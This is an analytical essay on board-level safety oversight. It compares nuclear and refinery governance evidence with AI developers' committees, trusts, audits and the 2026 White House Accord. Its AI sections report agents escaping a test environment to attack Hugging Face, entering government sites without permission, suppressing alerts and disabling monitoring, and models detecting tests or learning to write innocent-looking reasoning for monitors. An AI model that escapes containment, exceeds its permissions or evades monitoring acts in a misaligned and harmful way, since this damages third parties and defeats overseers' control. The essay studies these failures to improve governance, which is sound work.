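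The new owners might also have been hiding problems. Hausman chose measures that are hard to conceal, such as sudden drops in a reactor's output, which show up on the electricity meter. She also counted NRC actions against companies for withholding information or punishing workers who raised safety concerns. Both kinds of action became less common after the sales, but they were too rare to prove much.

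Market incentives are a likely reason for the improvement. When a reactor stops, its owner saves little money and loses all the revenue from the electricity it would have sold. A regulated utility could pass part of that loss to its customers, but a company selling at market prices could not. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, mainly because outages became shorter.

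Hausman generally found no extra effect from the number of reactors a company owned, although large fleets could have helped by spreading good practice between plants. Leaving out the 17 reactors that went to Exelon, the biggest buyer, made little difference except to the results on radiation exposure. Fleets may still have mattered if INPO was already spreading their methods to everyone else, because the reactors that stayed with utilities would then have improved too.

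A sale can change the board, executives, maintenance practices and source of income at once. The study measures the combined effect, so it can't show whether directors contributed. The study is also most informative about failures that interrupt production. An owner who sells electricity has less financial reason to look after spent fuel or guard the site than to prevent outages, unless the NRC is willing to close the plant over lapses in either.

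### The trouble with comparing boards

Neither David and colleagues nor Hausman recorded whether a reactor's owner had a board safety committee, how many directors were independent, whether any had run a plant, or how the company paid its executives. Their studies therefore do not isolate the effect of any of these practices.

A study across companies would first have to deal with reverse causation, because companies often form committees after accidents. Suppose there are 100 refining companies. Thirty have old plants and average six leaks a year each, and 70 have newer plants and average two. Twenty of the first group and ten of the second form a committee, and each committee cuts its company's leaks by a quarter. Companies with committees now average 3.5 leaks, and those without average about 2.6. Someone who simply compared the two averages could conclude that committees increase leaks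 by more than a third, when they actually reduce them.

Following the same companies over time would help, but before-and-after comparisons are also biased when reforms follow disasters. A better study would use companies that had to form a committee for a reason unrelated to their own safety. California's 2019 law comes close to creating those conditions, but it applied to only a few utilities, followed the state's deadliest wildfire and changed several other things at once.

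Better reporting can also make a successful reform look like a failure. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and staff report half of them. A new committee cuts incidents to 80 and persuades staff to report three-quarters of them. The recorded total rises from 50 to 60, although the company has become safer.

Bizet (2017) provides some evidence that monitoring can increase the number of reported safety events without making plants less safe. The study used a natural experiment at French nuclear plants to separate the effect of local monitoring from the reasons some plants had more of it. Monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how much care they took over safety. A researcher who counted only reported events could have wrongly concluded that monitoring made the plants more dangerous.

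Every available outcome has some version of this weakness:

- Injury counts are easy to obtain, but they mostly measure personal safety and companies can under-record them.
- Companies usually report their own spills and toxic releases, so a more careful company may report more.
- Deaths in mines are hard to hide, but most mines have none in a given year.
- A product recall follows a decision as well as a defect, so a diligent board may order more recalls than a negligent one.

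A study that combined data on deaths, regulators' inspection findings and companies' reports would be more convincing than one that relied on only one of them.

Reactors now scram so rarely that even an ideal experiment would take a long time. In such an experiment, a regulator would choose half of the reactors by lottery and require their owners to set up a directors' committee. If the committees cut scrams by a fifth from the current rate of about 0.5 per reactor per year, researchers would need about 1,400 reactor-years of data, or about 15 years from every reactor in the country, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At the scram rate of the late 1970s, about 130 reactor-years would have been enough.

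### How strong the evidence is for each practice

No study described here isolates the effect of a board safety committee on accidents. The case for such committees rests on investigations of individual companies and on the reasonable argument that someone on the board should have time to examine safety.

In the table below, "moderate" means that researchers compared many plants and found a substantial improvement, but could not rule out every other cause. "Weak" means that investigations or company records suggest a benefit, but without a fair comparison. "Very weak" means that there are only a few cases, and they conflict or have obvious alternative explanations. No row is graded "strong", which would require comparing similar companies with and without the practice. The first two rows are pressures from outside the boardroom, included because they have the best evidence.

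| Practice | Best evidence | Main doubt | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection by a regulator and industry peers | Outage risk halved at 47 reactors after 1979 | Inspection, training and equipment all changed together | Moderate for the package, weak for each part |
| Making owners bear the cost of shutdowns | Reactors sold to private generators had 28% fewer unplanned shutdowns and power changes for the same output | Sales also changed managers; the incentive is weaker for hazards that don't stop production | Moderate |
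| Giving directors process safety figures for each site | Leaks at Texas City rose 52% in two years while BP's injury rates improved | Directors might not have acted on the figures | Weak |
| Giving directors a source of information outside the chain of command | Peach Bottom's directors heard INPO's criticism of headquarters only when they asked for it | The NRC had already shut the plant and was demanding changes | Weak |
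| Linking executives' pay to safety | FirstEnergy's investigators found that bonuses at Davis-Besse favoured production | Harm from bad incentives does not prove that safety bonuses work; managers can influence the counts | Weak |
| Independent monitor reporting to the board | BP's monitor gave directors an expert view of five refineries | Texas City still drew a record penalty; no similar refineries without a monitor for comparison | Very weak |
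| Directors with technical experience | The CSB found that BP's board lacked it before Texas City | Boeing's committee had it and the door plug still came off | Very weak |
| Independent directors | GPU's outside directors pressed managers on specific faults at their reactors | No comparison with similar boards dominated by executives | Very weak |
| Board safety committee | GPU's committee followed up unresolved problems for a decade | BP, FirstEnergy and PG&E had committees before major failures; companies often form them after trouble | Very weak |

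## 2023 to 2026: Board safety oversight at AI developers

Four OpenAI directors used the board's strongest power in November 2023 when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors then left the board.

Safety was not clearly the reason for Sam Altman's dismissal. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, in which case it could not have examined the product's safety beforehand.

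Owners of refineries and reactors rarely face a revolt like this, because they keep the plant even if the staff resign. OpenAI's researchers could have taken much of the company's value to a competitor, so in practice the directors needed their support to dismiss anyone.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Four directors led it, including Altman, the chief executive, and several of the company's technical managers were also members. The committee was therefore part board safety committee and part management safety review committee, and Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

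In September 2024 OpenAI removed Altman and the managers from the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety of AI models, became its chair. OpenAI had recruited him to its board as a technical director. BP, by contrast, had gone for years without appointing the process safety expert that the CSB wanted on its board. According to Peters, a reporter at The Verge, managers would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

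Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he names, then decides whether to release the model. The committee can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. As written, these rules let a release go ahead unless the directors object.

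The committee gained stronger powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it created a profit-making business under its control. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, spent about a year reviewing the plan. They let it proceed on conditions that included these:

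- the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests;
- the committee belongs to the Foundation's board but oversees safety throughout OpenAI, and can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it;
- the committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors;
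- within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also be directors of the company.

The power to halt a release goes well beyond what nuclear oversight committees usually have, since most of them only advise.

At the time of the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board. In September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for having a second such director, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making models do what their developers intend, and was advising the US government on AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. He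 and Kolter therefore seem to satisfy the requirement for two directors who are not on that board.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make that risk acceptable. He also asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify. The committee he was joining is hard to judge that way. In late 2025 Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

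### Anthropic's Trust

In 2023, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board whose members have no financial stake in the company. The trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the company planned for that share to rise in stages to a majority. They influence the company by choosing directors, who oversee the chief executive, but they don't approve individual models.

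Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, staff wrote a report on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. The chief executive and a manager called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to release it. Before a release, they had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the report and any feedback on it from inside or outside the company. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

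Anthropic's directors were supposed to see evidence about each model, while BP's had seen only merged figures for many sites. But a director who received a long technical report the evening before a launch could make little use of it, and one who disagreed with the decision to launch would also have had to win over the rest of the board. The trustees could act only through the directors they had elected, and replacing directors would take too long to stop a release planned for the following week.

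A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision in case the experiment failed. Investors could use it to weaken the Trust during a dispute over safety, although they would need broad agreement.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have published much less about what their directors do. Under the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, internal management safety councils review the response when a model nears a dangerous capability. Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed in 2025 to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, but it did so to settle a shareholder lawsuit about competition law.

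Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) leaves decisions about dangerous models to senior managers. xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) makes designated "risk owners" inside the company responsible for particular risks. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director who opposes him, and Elon Musk has similar power over xAI. Independent directors at these companies can investigate, object and resign, but they can't expect to win a dispute with the chief executive.

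### Agents that escaped their tests

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a task by itself. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment where the company was testing their ability to attack computer systems. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

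If that is right, managers could not have warned the committee during the attack, because they did not know about it. The directors could still have asked beforehand how the company would detect an escape and whether anyone had tested the alarm.

They may also have had many smaller failures to learn from. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were OpenAI's own reports, not confirmed attacks. Like the vapour releases at Texas City, the incidents were frequent enough to tally. It is not known whether or when the committee first received a tally.

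AI agents can interfere with a count of monitoring alerts. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A refinery's staff may fail to report a leak, but the pipe can't interfere with the report. If an AI developer's alerts fall by half, directors need to know whether agents misbehaved less or got better at hiding it.

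Other developers had this problem too. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. In September OpenAI published a new disclosure framework and promised to report incidents even when unsure of their significance.

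OpenAI also let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The Baker Panel's investigation took more than a year. A short investigation was still useful in a fast-moving industry, but a board could not treat it as a full account of how the company managed safety.

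### The pauses and the withheld model

After the attack, OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times. These decisions are some of the best evidence that an AI developer will accept delay for safety, but they are much weaker evidence about its board.

| Event in 2026 | Who explained it publicly | Known role of the board committee | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI and outside investigators | Unknown | A technical report |
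| Training pauses, August | OpenAI | None in the company's account | The reasons, and when the main run restarted |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI | Reportedly had the final say | Test results and remaining risks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | OpenAI's head of safety systems | None in the Associated Press report | A short explanation |

In its first announcement, on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "critical" ability in cyberattacks, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that by 18 August the company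 was also shifting resources from frontier training to safety.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks while it improved network isolation, monitoring and the training meant to keep models within their instructions. It delayed a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August. It then judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In describing these decisions, the company calls itself "we" and mentions neither the board nor the committee.

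OpenAI's evidence included a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave models a chance to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement, but a director should ask how many tests there were. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no attempt in 100 independent tests ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). About 700 agents took part in the July attack, and if each of that many agents had a 3% chance of misbehaving, about 21 would do so on average. A director should also ask whether the model could tell that it was being tested, since some models can.

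In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. A few days later it withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns. The Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

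Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had named. The committee may have been briefed or pressed for the delay. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), reported that the committee had the final say over new models, including Astra. It also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents and that OpenAI had not answered questions about his position.

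The committee's invisibility isn't necessarily a bad sign. If researchers object to a model and managers withhold it, the checks below the board have worked, and directors have nothing to overrule. A harder test would come if managers wanted to release a model that the committee thought unsafe. No such case is publicly known, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the committee would use its power.

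The committee's veto over releases also comes late in a model's development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, so the veto could not have stopped them. The committee also oversees development and can require other safeguards. To prevent a similar accident, it would have to use those powers before dangerous tests as well as before launches.

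Commercial pressure makes board oversight harder. Toner, the former director, called the September delay a good decision in an interview reproduced in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But she said the developers were locked in a race and, without a settled science of safe development, were improvising. A utility that shuts an unsafe reactor loses revenue until it restarts, but an AI developer that pauses may also lose its lead to a competitor. Its directors have no equivalent of INPO to tell them whether that competitor is neglecting safety.

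### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Directors depend on staff whose job is to find problems, and in 2026 there were two public disputes about such staff at OpenAI. The first was about the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, the month of the attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. A committee that relies on such a team should hear about any reorganisation from the team as well as from the executives who ordered it.

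In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI oversight bodies and published their letter. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outsiders in good faith under rules that were still changing. They warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

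*H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* (reporter.gr) reports that OpenAI denied dismissing the researchers for raising safety concerns. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could have made the remaining staff more cautious about reporting problems, and managers would have difficulty finding out. At Millstone, the NRC ordered independent oversight of how the company treated staff who raised concerns. OpenAI's committee could commission similar oversight without waiting for a regulator to order it.

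The letter also warned that a technical safeguard was getting weaker. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers said Korbak had investigated a drop in how well this worked on models of Astra's class. Korbak and his colleagues wanted developers to stop making changes that would weaken it further. OpenAI said it agreed that models should remain monitorable and was investing in the problem. Directors could use a measure of how reliably monitors can read a model's reasoning as a leading indicator.

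Balesni had discussed some of his work with board members before he lost his job, according to the letter. So OpenAI's directors had closer contact with their safety staff than Philadelphia Electric's directors had with INPO before Peach Bottom closed. However, informal contact like this can end when the people involved leave.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

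The Accord calls for four layers of control, which closely resemble the layers of checking at an industrial plant:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It must also make sure they don't enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
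4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

A committee that must ensure repairs needs some way to insist on them, such as control over a budget or a veto over releases. OpenAI's committee has a veto, at least formally.

The agreement is voluntary, and Trump described it as morally binding. Business Standard notes that it does not create a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility that the measures would eventually become law. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg called the agreement a start and said boards would independently review the auditors' reports.

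The text of the commitment fits on one page, so companies have plenty of room to interpret it. One company could create a committee of experts that meets every month, another could add a paragraph to its audit committee's charter, and both could claim to have met the commitment.

Meta has already tried a similar arrangement for privacy. Under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the company, then called Facebook, had to form a privacy committee of independent directors and hire an outside assessor to report to the committee every quarter. Zuckerberg could not dismiss the committee's members on his own. In 2023 the commission said that the assessor had found several gaps in Meta's privacy programme, and alleged that the company had not fully complied with the settlement. The committee had not made sure that Meta fixed all the problems the assessor found.

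### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI took a step towards the third layer on 16 November, when it named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the Accord. The table combines details from ITPro, Mother Jones and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the AI blogger thezvi.

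| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
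| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported critics' argument that this programme fell well short of that promise. Apollo's staff can speak only to people OpenAI has chosen, whereas an employee can ask a colleague an unplanned question. The Baker Panel could interview hourly workers without BP's lawyers in the room, even though BP's chief executive had appointed its members.

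The blogger credited OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors. He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a gap that matters particularly to directors. Technical tests can show that a monitor misses certain behaviour, but they won't reveal that managers skipped a required review, which is the kind of failure an audit at a refinery should find.

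Apollo's terms are another reason the board committee needs its own copy of the findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its public reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Some of this can legitimately be kept from the public, since details of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. That doesn't justify keeping it from the directors, who could read the full report and ask about every statement OpenAI declined to confirm.

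### What the law requires of boards

The European Union comes closest to specifying a board structure. Its AI Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to say clearly who oversees, manages and checks severe risks. They can meet the oversight requirement by assigning the task to a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

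California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the structure of the board to each company. Large developers must publish a safety framework, describe the internal governance that will implement it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Directors and officers must receive those reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except that anyone accused of wrongdoing does not see the report about them. If staff trust the channel enough to use it, directors will have a regular source of bad news that doesn't depend on the chief executive passing it on, which Philadelphia Electric's directors lacked.

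New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and also focuses on safety plans and incident reports rather than boards. Directors of AI developers incorporated in Delaware have the same duty of oversight that Boeing's shareholders invoked.

California's lawsuit could have more influence on OpenAI's directors than any of these rules. The state is suing both the Foundation and the company, alleging that they misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total, although it could count violations differently. More importantly, the state wants OpenAI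 to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order on how OpenAI develops and tests models. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming an internal culture that put growth before safety. His lawyers would have good reason to ask for the committee's minutes as evidence of that culture.

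## Which board practices would transfer to AI developers

Many researchers look to nuclear power as a model for safety oversight at AI developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of such work, describes the writing on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic about adapting proven methods. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which compares AI with clinical research and aviation, is more cautious. It points out that AI changes quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in a model than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

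### How the hazards differ

Engineers knew how a refinery could explode long before the explosion at Texas City. They can list most of the ways flammable liquid might escape and add a safeguard against each. Nobody can write a comparable list for a frontier model, because some of its abilities surprise the people who built it. Schuett (2023) adds in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that many of the risks have no precedent, so developers have to forecast their likelihood with little accident history.

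Models also change faster than plants. INPO evaluates each American nuclear plant every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the interval between major AI releases at about 110 days. At that pace, six or seven releases would fall between two evaluations.

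The danger also starts earlier with AI than with nuclear power. A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had not released. Software is also easy to copy, so a board that withdraws a model has to know where every copy is running, whereas a reactor stays in one place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the intangibility of software among the main objections to an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

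The companies also differ. In 1979 most American utilities served separate territories, so they lost little by sharing good maintenance methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Founders control the votes at some of them, and developers have no shared insurer that charges careless companies more.

One reply is that an industry normally lacks agreed measures soon after its first serious accidents. Nuclear utilities had to build theirs after the accident, and the NRC did not begin requiring probabilistic risk assessments until 1988. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained authority only after senior executives reviewed it. Refiners waited five years after Texas City for a common way to count leaks.

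That reply has a limit, because AI developers would have to build their measures while the models kept changing. A reactor hardly changed between 1985 and 2005, so a measure that suited it in 1985 still suited it 20 years later. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, audits of surrounding systems such as logs and access controls more slowly, and audits of governance slowest of all. If they are right, practices that determine who hears bad news and who can act on it should transfer better than practices that need a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is.

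### Directors with technical safety experience

The evidence that expert directors prevent accidents is very weak, and Boeing's safety committee included expert directors when the door plug came off. The argument for having them is that someone on the board has to recognise when a good safety figure should not reassure anyone.

Suppose managers report that a filter blocks 99% of requests for help making a biological weapon. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). A director who had worked on such filters would ask how many attempts an account can make before the company suspends it.

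OpenAI has already recruited two such people, Kolter and Christiano. But a retired reactor operator may have spent 40 years with machines much like the ones a utility's board oversees, and nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. Specialists still disagree about basic matters, such as how likely a model is to deceive its testers. A board with a single expert may adopt that person's opinion without being able to judge it. It would be safer to have two, one who has tested models and one who has run a dangerous plant and knows how organisations lose track of bad news.

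There are few qualified candidates. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a 2026 survey of directors at companies in general, in which only 23% described themselves as fluent in AI. Judging a test for deception takes much more than fluency. Many people who can do this work for an AI developer, own shares in one or may want a job at one. Utilities avoid much of this conflict of interest by recruiting retired admirals and executives, but the frontier AI industry is too new to have many retirees.

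### Reports that stay separate on the way up

BP's directors could not see the condition of Texas City because managers had merged its figures with those of other sites. An AI developer could start giving its board separate figures immediately, since this needs no new science. Choosing what to report on would be hard, because a training run may start and finish between two board meetings, while a refinery lasts for decades, and a large developer may have thousands of small experiments under way. Directors could ask for separate figures on every run above a set amount of computing, and on any smaller run that had a serious incident.

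They would also need separate figures for different uses of the same model, because a combined figure that included thousands of routine tasks could hide frequent misbehaviour in a few tests of its hacking ability.

Managers can merge opinions as well as numbers. If two of five evaluators think a model is unsafe, an executive might honestly write that the team was broadly comfortable with it. The committee could require that it receive every dissenting evaluator's note unedited. INPO did something similar when it put its frankest concerns about Peach Bottom in a separate note.

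Separate reporting should help even where a founder controls the votes, because an average can mislead a founder too, but it won't make anyone act on the figures.

### Leading indicators

Safety indicators that suited BP's refineries gave little warning of the Macondo blowout. An AI developer that copied them would repeat, on a larger scale, the mistake of relying on indicators suited to a different kind of operation.

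*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts have no consensus, problems where AI clashes with established risk management, and problems where people agree on what to do but companies don't do it. Directors can use these categories to choose practices, starting with the agreed ones. For example, people agree that a company should repair a known hole in the network that isolates its agents, so the committee can track how many of these repairs are late. The committee should also see estimates of whether a model would deceive its testers, but it should not treat them as settled measurements.

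Drills are another source of indicators. Just as a refinery tests its relief valves, a developer can stage harmless escapes and record how many its monitoring team catches. The number of drills matters because a team that catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of escapes, at the usual 95% confidence level ($0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$).

Schuett explains that test results alone can mislead a board because developers may not test for a particular ability, laboratory results may not hold elsewhere, and the people who build a model often run the tests. Directors should therefore see a list of the tests the company decided not to run, with the reasons.

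The analogy is weakest when developers train a model on the same measure they use to check it. Inspecting a pipe doesn't change how it corrodes, but if engineers keep training a model until monitors find nothing wrong in its written reasoning, they may only have taught it to write innocent-looking reasoning. The indicator would then improve as the danger grew. Unlike a refinery with its pressure gauges, an AI developer needs someone outside the training team to keep some tests private.

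### A monitor who reports to the board and publishes

BP's independent monitor had direct access to directors and a list of promises to check, but a narrow remit and little control over what the public read. An AI developer could give a monitor a similar list, starting with its safety framework. None of the four outside assessors OpenAI named in November has the job of checking such a list.

Several researchers have proposed a permanent version inside the company, an internal audit function that reports to the board instead of the chief executive. Schuett argues for one because outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A chief risk officer estimates risks for the board, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust those estimates. If managers reported that a model had passed its safety tests, for example, an auditor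 might add that the team had skipped two of them. Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive confidential warnings from staff.

*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* applies a wider structure, common in finance, to AI companies. The teams that build a product manage its risks, a separate risk team supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check the work of both. When Schuett wrote, frontier AI developers did not appear to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. OpenAI has since formed its safety committee, and the White House Accord calls for every signatory to have one. But in December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was auditing developers' governance as a whole.

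Gomez and colleagues considered whether employees or an outside firm should run internal audit. Employees know the company's systems and keep its secrets in-house, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to those secrets and may not understand how the company really operates. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which an employee runs internal audit, reports to the board and brings in outside specialists.

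They found it harder to settle how often audits should happen. The computing power used in training doubles roughly every six months, so it would quadruple between annual audits. Full quarterly audits are rare in any industry because each takes weeks of staff time. They suggest annual audits of governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas after an incident, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Even a rapid review would take almost half the 110 days between major releases, so it could easily finish after the decision it was meant to inform.

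Secrecy is the other obstacle. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to limit what each auditor sees, such as tiered access and secure rooms. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models mainly by studying the company's responses to detailed assumptions, without directly inspecting most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but the reviewer has to trust the company's answers. Publishing findings without revealing secrets is easier. A monitor could publish the number of overdue recommendations and the controls they concern, and withhold technical details until the company has fixed the weakness.

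Schuett concedes that auditors would slow developers down, that executives may find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He thinks some delay would also benefit the companies. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. He also doubts that voluntary adoption is enough and expects governments will eventually have to regulate. The EU's code of practice already calls for signatories to have someone assess how they manage severe risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

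The practice of appointing a monitor should transfer fairly well, because a monitor can check whether a company kept a promise without needing a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The best evidence of a monitor's independence would be a published report that the chief executive disliked.

### An INPO for AI

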